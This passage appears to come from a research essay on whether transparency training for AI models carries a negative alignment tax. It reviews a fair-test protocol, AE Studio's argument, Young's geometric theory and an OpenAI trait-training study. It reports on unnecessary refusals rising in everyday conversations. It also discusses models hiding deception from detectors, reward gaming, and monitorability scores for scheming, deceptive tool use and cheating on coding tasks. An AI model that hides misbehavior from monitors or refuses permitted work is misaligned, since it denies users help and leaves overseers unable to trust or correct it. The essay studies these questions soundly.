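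An AI system built this way would keep beliefs and desires in separate parts, and a reward based on reading the beliefs would update only the desires. Byrnes admits that if the system happened to hit on a deceptive plan that didn't set off the detector, the reward would still make it more likely to repeat that plan. Today's language models lack this separation. A commenter on his post suggested gradient routing, which restricts an update to chosen parameters, but added that it isn't clear whether parameters for desires alone exist or how to create them.

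The case for a ban is strongest when training penalizes misbehavior that a tool detects, because the model can then avoid the penalty by hiding the misbehavior instead of stopping it. Many of the transparency objectives in the earlier sections don't penalize misbehavior specifically. For example, Oskin's penalty is the same whether a unit detects deception or the word "than", so the model gains nothing from hiding deception in particular. Such an objective can still produce units that look readable but aren't, so both sides of the dispute have reason to keep some tools out of training and use them only to check the result.

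### A protocol for a fair test

1. Before training, write down the main-task tests, the transparency tests, the margin for each, and the number of runs. Derive the margin for the loss from the amount of extra compute that would be acceptable.
2. Train one baseline with the same data and number of parameters, and another with the same total compute. If the transparency objective uses labels, add a control that learns the same labels without the transparent structure. Add another with an ordinary regularizer.
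3. Give every method the same number of tuning trials, including trials of learning rate and weight decay for the baselines. Choose all settings on a validation set.
4. Fix the settings and train every model again with new seeds. Use the variation between the tuning runs to check that the planned number of runs is large enough.
5. Report the main loss separately from the auxiliary loss, at several values of $\lambda$. Convert any gap into training compute, and report inference compute and labeling as well.
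6. Test the models on inputs that differ in kind from the training data, after fine-tuning, and with many attempts per question. Use every seed, since models with equal loss may differ most on these tests.
7. Measure transparency with people and tools that had no part in training. For models that reason in writing, test monitorability separately, because a lower loss can mean that a model needs to write less of its reasoning down.
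8. Repeat the comparison at three or more model sizes, with new baselines at each. For every test, report whether the transparent model was better, worse, equivalent within the margin, or too close to call.

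## The argument that transparency training has a negative alignment tax

If a fair test showed that a transparency objective improves the main task, even a developer with no interest in safety would have a reason to use it. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, makes a similar argument about alignment as a whole in *The case for a negative alignment tax*. The post barely mentions transparency, so applying its argument to transparency objectives takes an extra step.

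### AE Studio's argument

AE Studio starts from the premise that some properties make an AI system both safer and more capable. It argues that companies will adopt whatever helps them build more capable AI because they have an enormous financial incentive to do so. Methods that improve both safety and capability would therefore spread even among companies that don't care about safety, and AE Studio concludes that researchers should look for such methods.

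On this view, a negative tax is better than no tax, because a careless developer has no reason to use a method that merely does no harm. According to the EA Forum's entry on the alignment tax, Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax, for instance by persuading them or helping them coordinate, and reducing it. If the tax were negative, developers would not need persuading to use the method.

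According to AE Studio, such a method could give developers more of both safety and performance than before, but they would still have to trade one for the other at the margin. AE Studio also warns against "safetywashing", or passing off ordinary capability gains as safety work.

In AE Studio's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. So the idea of a negative alignment tax has sympathizers, but a survey can't show that methods with a negative tax exist.

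### The evidence from human feedback

AE Studio's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers the second rates highly. RLHF made models less toxic and much more useful, and all the leading labs adopted it. AE Studio quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper reporting that this kind of training improved the capabilities of large models but reduced those of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

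RLHF rewards usefulness directly, though, since people prefer useful answers. AE Studio notes that GPT-4 is both more useful and more aligned than its base model, the version before RLHF. One commenter replied that usefulness and alignment are nearly the same thing here, because a model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned. The commenter's example of a positive tax would be a base model that sometimes writes expert code with a deliberate backdoor and a trained model that reliably writes novice code without one.

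A transparency objective has no such built-in link to usefulness. Nobody prefers an answer because the units that produced it had values near 0 or 1. The objective can improve performance on the main task only indirectly, through better features or regularization, and those effects vary by method. AE Studio's own self-modeling study, by Premakumar and colleagues, found a slight gain in accuracy on only one of its three tasks.

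The post comes closest to discussing transparency when AE Studio calls o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the strongest evidence that rewarding each step of a chain of thought improves both capability and alignment. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that o1 was trained this way.

AE Studio's 2025 follow-up, *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, compares alignment with solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. It lists ten more examples, but concedes that not every alignment technique will have a negative tax. Some of the ten don't fit the claim well. One averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF to limit the loss of earlier abilities, which only reduces a positive tax. Another has a model generate, recombine and refine its answers to planning problems, which is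 hard to distinguish from ordinary capability research. A commenter worried that a government subsidizing alignment might not recognize capability work presented as safety work.

The most relevant example is Step-KTO, a method that marks each step of a mathematical solution, and the final answer, as correct or incorrect. AE Studio reports that Step-KTO made models more accurate and their reasoning more interpretable. But marking the steps also gives the model more information about how to solve the problem. To show that transparency caused the gain, researchers would have to reward clear steps without revealing which ones are correct.

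### Three different claims

"Transparency training has a negative tax" can mean at least three things:

- The improvement claim is that a model does better on the main task with the objective than the same model does without it.
- The best-use claim is that the objective improves the main task more than anything else a developer could do with the same resources.
- The safe-system claim is that the objective makes a safe system cheaper to build than an equally capable unsafe one.

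The improvement claim can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a developer trains a model with and without a transparency objective, at two settings of weight decay, and gets these scores on the main task:

| | Usual weight decay | Well-tuned weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Without the transparency objective | 70 | 72 |
| With the transparency objective | 72 | 72 |

The objective adds 2 points at the usual weight decay, so the tax is −2, but it adds nothing when weight decay is well tuned. A developer who cares only about capability will tune weight decay and stop there, since that means changing one number and needs no concept labels or special layers. Han and colleagues found that the usual setting often isn't the best one, so tuning it is a realistic alternative to the objective.

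The result in the table would still give a developer who values transparency even slightly a reason to use the method, because it wouldn't reduce performance. But the adoption step of AE Studio's argument would fail, because it requires the method to spread among developers who don't value transparency at all.

The safe-system claim can fail even if the best-use claim is true. Suppose that reaching some level of capability costs $100 million by the best ordinary method and $90 million with the transparency objective. To make the model safe, somebody still has to read it, find what is wrong, fix it and check the result, which might cost another $25 million. The safe system then costs $115 million, while a careless developer can use the same objective, skip the safety work and spend only $90 million. Transparency may have made the safety work much cheaper than it would have been for an opaque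 model, but the safe system still costs more than the unsafe one.

One of the post's commenters similarly wrote that alignment work can make AI more useful on average, while the easiest dangerous system remains easier to build than the easiest friendly one. AE Studio agreed that the average effect doesn't settle the comparison. It said it was looking for methods that improve both alignment and capability so much that developers would choose them over methods with similar capability gains and no alignment benefit.

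### Whether zero is the lowest possible tax

Another commenter argued that the lowest possible tax is zero, and gave the example of an AI agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable. Also checking whether it is ethical takes a little longer, so the ethical check has a small positive tax, even though both checks use the same technique. The commenter also expected that RLHF would make a model more capable if people were asked to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness than if they were asked to consider both.

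AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either alignment or capability, depending on how developers use them, while others inherently improve both, and it put RLHF in the second group. Inherently improving both is the right property to look for, but RLHF is a doubtful example because developers can use it to reward helpfulness alone.

Whether zero is the minimum depends on what the safe system is compared with. Let $C(x)$ be the cost of building system $x$, let $A$ be the set of all systems with some level of capability, and let $S$ be the safe ones among them. Then

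$$\min_{x \in S} C(x) \;\ge\; \min_{x \in A} C(x)$$

because every safe system is also in $A$. Measured against the cheapest system of any kind, then, safety can never have a negative tax. Measured against the cheapest unsafe system, it can. If the cheapest safe system costs $90 million and the cheapest unsafe one $100 million, safety saves $10 million. For that to happen, the cheap method has to make a system safe no matter who uses it. If a developer can strip out the safety and keep the saving, there is an unsafe system at $90 million or less.

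A commenter also objected that if a lab knows a better way to raise capability than a given alignment method, spending the money on alignment is a positive tax even if the method raises capability somewhat. AE Studio answered that some alignment techniques might be the most cost-effective way to improve certain capabilities. Neither of its posts tests this best-use claim for a transparency objective.

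One commenter objected that, in the limit, an agent that pursues goal A will do worse at A if it must also serve goal B. Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's CEO, replied that this is why an agent's own goals should include the welfare of others, and that many social skills may require such goals anyway.

For training losses, the objection is correct in the ideal case. If ordinary training already found the parameters with the lowest possible main loss on new data, no auxiliary loss could lower it further. Real training falls short of that, so an auxiliary loss could help, but by no more than the shortfall. Better-tuned weight decay is a candidate for reducing the same shortfall, and more data or a better optimizer may be others.

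The harshest critic in the comments argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse, because it trains models to avoid what people can recognize as bad and so hides failures that researchers might otherwise study. AE Studio agreed that RLHF is far from a solution, but said it was empirically false that current models would be better aligned without it. It said that without some technique like it, models would tell anyone who asked how to make anthrax. The worry about hidden failures applies even more to transparency training, because an objective that makes a model look readable when it isn't would hide the problems it was meant to expose.

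### Young's geometric theory

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, tries to derive the tax from the geometry of a model's activations. The theory assumes that safety corresponds to a single direction, a vector $v$ of length 1, so that shifting the activations along $v$ makes the model safer. Each capability also has a direction, the one in which it improves fastest, and together these directions span a capability subspace. Young defines the tax rate as

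$$\tau = \lVert P_C v \rVert^2$$

where $P_C v$ is the projection of $v$ onto the capability subspace, the part of the safety direction that lies within it. The rate is 0 if safety is perpendicular to every capability and 1 if it lies entirely within the subspace.

In a two-dimensional example, a single capability points along the horizontal axis. If safety points 60 degrees away from it, then $v = (0.5, 0.87)$, the projection is 0.5 and the tax rate is 0.25. At 120 degrees, $v = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and the projection is −0.5, but the tax rate is still 0.25. A step of length 0.1 along $v$ raises capability by 0.05 in the first case and lowers it by 0.05 in the second. Squaring removes the sign, so the tax rate measures how closely safety and capability are linked but not whether the link helps or hurts. The signed difference in scores that Sun and colleagues use would distinguish the two cases.

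Other parts of Young's theory keep the sign. If training can shift the activations by at most a distance $B$, and the angle between safety and capability is $\alpha$, the largest safety gain $\Delta_S$ for a given capability change $\Delta_C$ is

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

With $B = 1$, this gives:

| Capability change | Largest safety gain at 60° | Largest safety gain at 120° |
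|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The safest reachable model is more capable than the original at 60 degrees and less capable at 120 degrees. In Young's "Negative tax" result, a capability improvement that points partly toward safety adds to the safety gain. So the theory can represent a gain that its tax rate can't.

The text also sometimes ignores the sign. Young describes an angle near zero as the hard case, where any safety gain comes with an almost equal loss of capability. But at $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so safety and capability rise together. The hard case is 180 degrees, where $\Delta_S = -\Delta_C$, although the tax rate is 1 at both angles.

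The geometry also shows that the improvement claim can be true when the best-use claim is false. At 60 degrees, a developer who pursues only safety gains 0.5 in capability, while one who spends the same budget on capability alone gains 1. No direction increases capability more than the capability axis itself, so in this theory a safety objective can at best match spending on capability alone, and only at an angle of zero. Real developers don't know the ideal direction, and an auxiliary loss might help training find it, but Young's theory doesn't cover that.

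Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Two unrelated directions in a space of $d$ dimensions have an average squared projection of $1/d$, so 40 unrelated capabilities add about 0.01 to the tax rate in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Larger models should therefore have less accidental overlap, and so fewer accidental benefits too. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves would remain. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same skills as manipulation.

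Young reports no experiments, and says that existing results consistent with the theory aren't evidence for it, because they would also fit many other theories. The theory also applies only to small changes, and assumes that a model encodes safety and capability as linear directions.

The theory is an awkward fit for transparency in particular. Rotating a layer's activations and adjusting the weights to match can make readable units unreadable without changing any angle in the theory or any of the model's predictions. So no single direction in activation space can represent how readable the units are.

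### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

The most interesting recent evidence comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model to show 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Another of the traits is metacognitive transparency, which they describe as the ability to explain one's thinking process. A response shows this trait when a person can inspect its assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections.

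A language model wrote realistic conversations in 12 domains, such as health, law and engineering, each designed to make one of the traits difficult to show. Each conversation had its own grading criteria. In one, a user has lost the data for a lab report due in 45 minutes, and a good response helps without inventing numbers. These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of compute, but was trained only on the standard mixture.

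The trained model scored 0.467 for metacognitive transparency on held-out conversations, compared with 0.323 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better, in the statistical sense, on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often: refusals on the alignment tests rose from 13.2% to 23.9%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 tests measured the trained traits themselves, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is a small alignment tax if the extra refusals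 were unnecessary.

None of those results measures capability in the narrower sense that a negative tax requires. For that, Jagadeesh and colleagues ran four other tests:

| Test | Baseline | With trait training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 71.5% | 76.2% | 4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2% | 71.0% | 4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
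| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4% | 30.5% | 7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | 1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The trained model scored higher on all four, and two of the differences are well above zero. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that they found no loss of capability, but the scores support the stronger conclusion that the model became more transparent by one measure and more capable than a compute-matched baseline. However, they don't report repeated training runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

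Crediting the gain to transparency is much harder, because the model learned all 15 traits at once and no run tested metacognitive transparency alone. Several of the other traits sound like general competence. "Bounded initiative", for instance, means advancing an ambiguous task in small, reviewable steps, which could well help with software engineering.

The better results in science and coding might come from the new conversations alone, not from rewarding the traits. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It showed no significant improvement over the baseline on ten tests of alignment and health, while trait training improved seven of them. That is good evidence that the trait rewards caused the alignment gains. But the researchers report no capability scores for this control, so we don't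 know whether the trait rewards also caused the gains in science and coding.

This transparency is also limited, because responses are graded on what they explain, and an explanation can be clear without matching the computation that produced the answer. Jagadeesh and colleagues did measure monitorability on three tests of misbehavior, using the same kind of score as Xiong and colleagues. The score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on a test of scheming, from 0.858 to 0.888 on deceptive use of tools, and from 0.513 to 0.561 on cheating at impossible coding tasks. The training therefore didn't make the model harder to monitor on these tests and may have made it easier.

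### What would establish each claim

The comparison in the OpenAI study is close to what is needed to test whether transparency training improves capabilities. A full test would compare a run that rewards only metacognitive transparency with a control that uses the same conversations without that reward, and give both the same capability tests. With repeated training runs, the whole confidence interval for the gain should lie above zero. The same standard applies to objectives that act on units or concepts, and so far Steerling-8B's concept module seems to make prediction slightly worse at matched compute.

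The best-use claim needs to be tested against stronger alternatives. OpenAI's baseline filled the disputed 5% of its data with more of the standard mixture, which is reasonable but not necessarily the best option. A developer focused on capability might have used harder coding problems. Researchers would have to give each alternative the same budget and tuning, as in the fair-test protocol. Nobody can test every alternative, so the claim would remain provisional, but it would be credible if transparency training beat well-tuned weight decay, better data and a larger model.

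Testing the safe-system claim requires a standard of safety and a level of capability. One team would have to meet both, while another would have to meet only the level of capability and could copy anything the first team does. If the safe system still cost less, the claim would hold for that standard. A cheaper but partial test is to try to remove the transparency from a finished model while keeping its performance. If brief fine-tuning makes the model opaque again without lowering its scores, the unsafe version gets the benefit too.

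Wide adoption of a transparency method would be limited evidence of a negative alignment tax, because it would show that developers find the method worth using but not why. Labs adopted RLHF because it made models more helpful as well as safer. A lab could adopt a transparency objective because it makes models easier to debug, then drop it when a cheaper debugging tool comes along.
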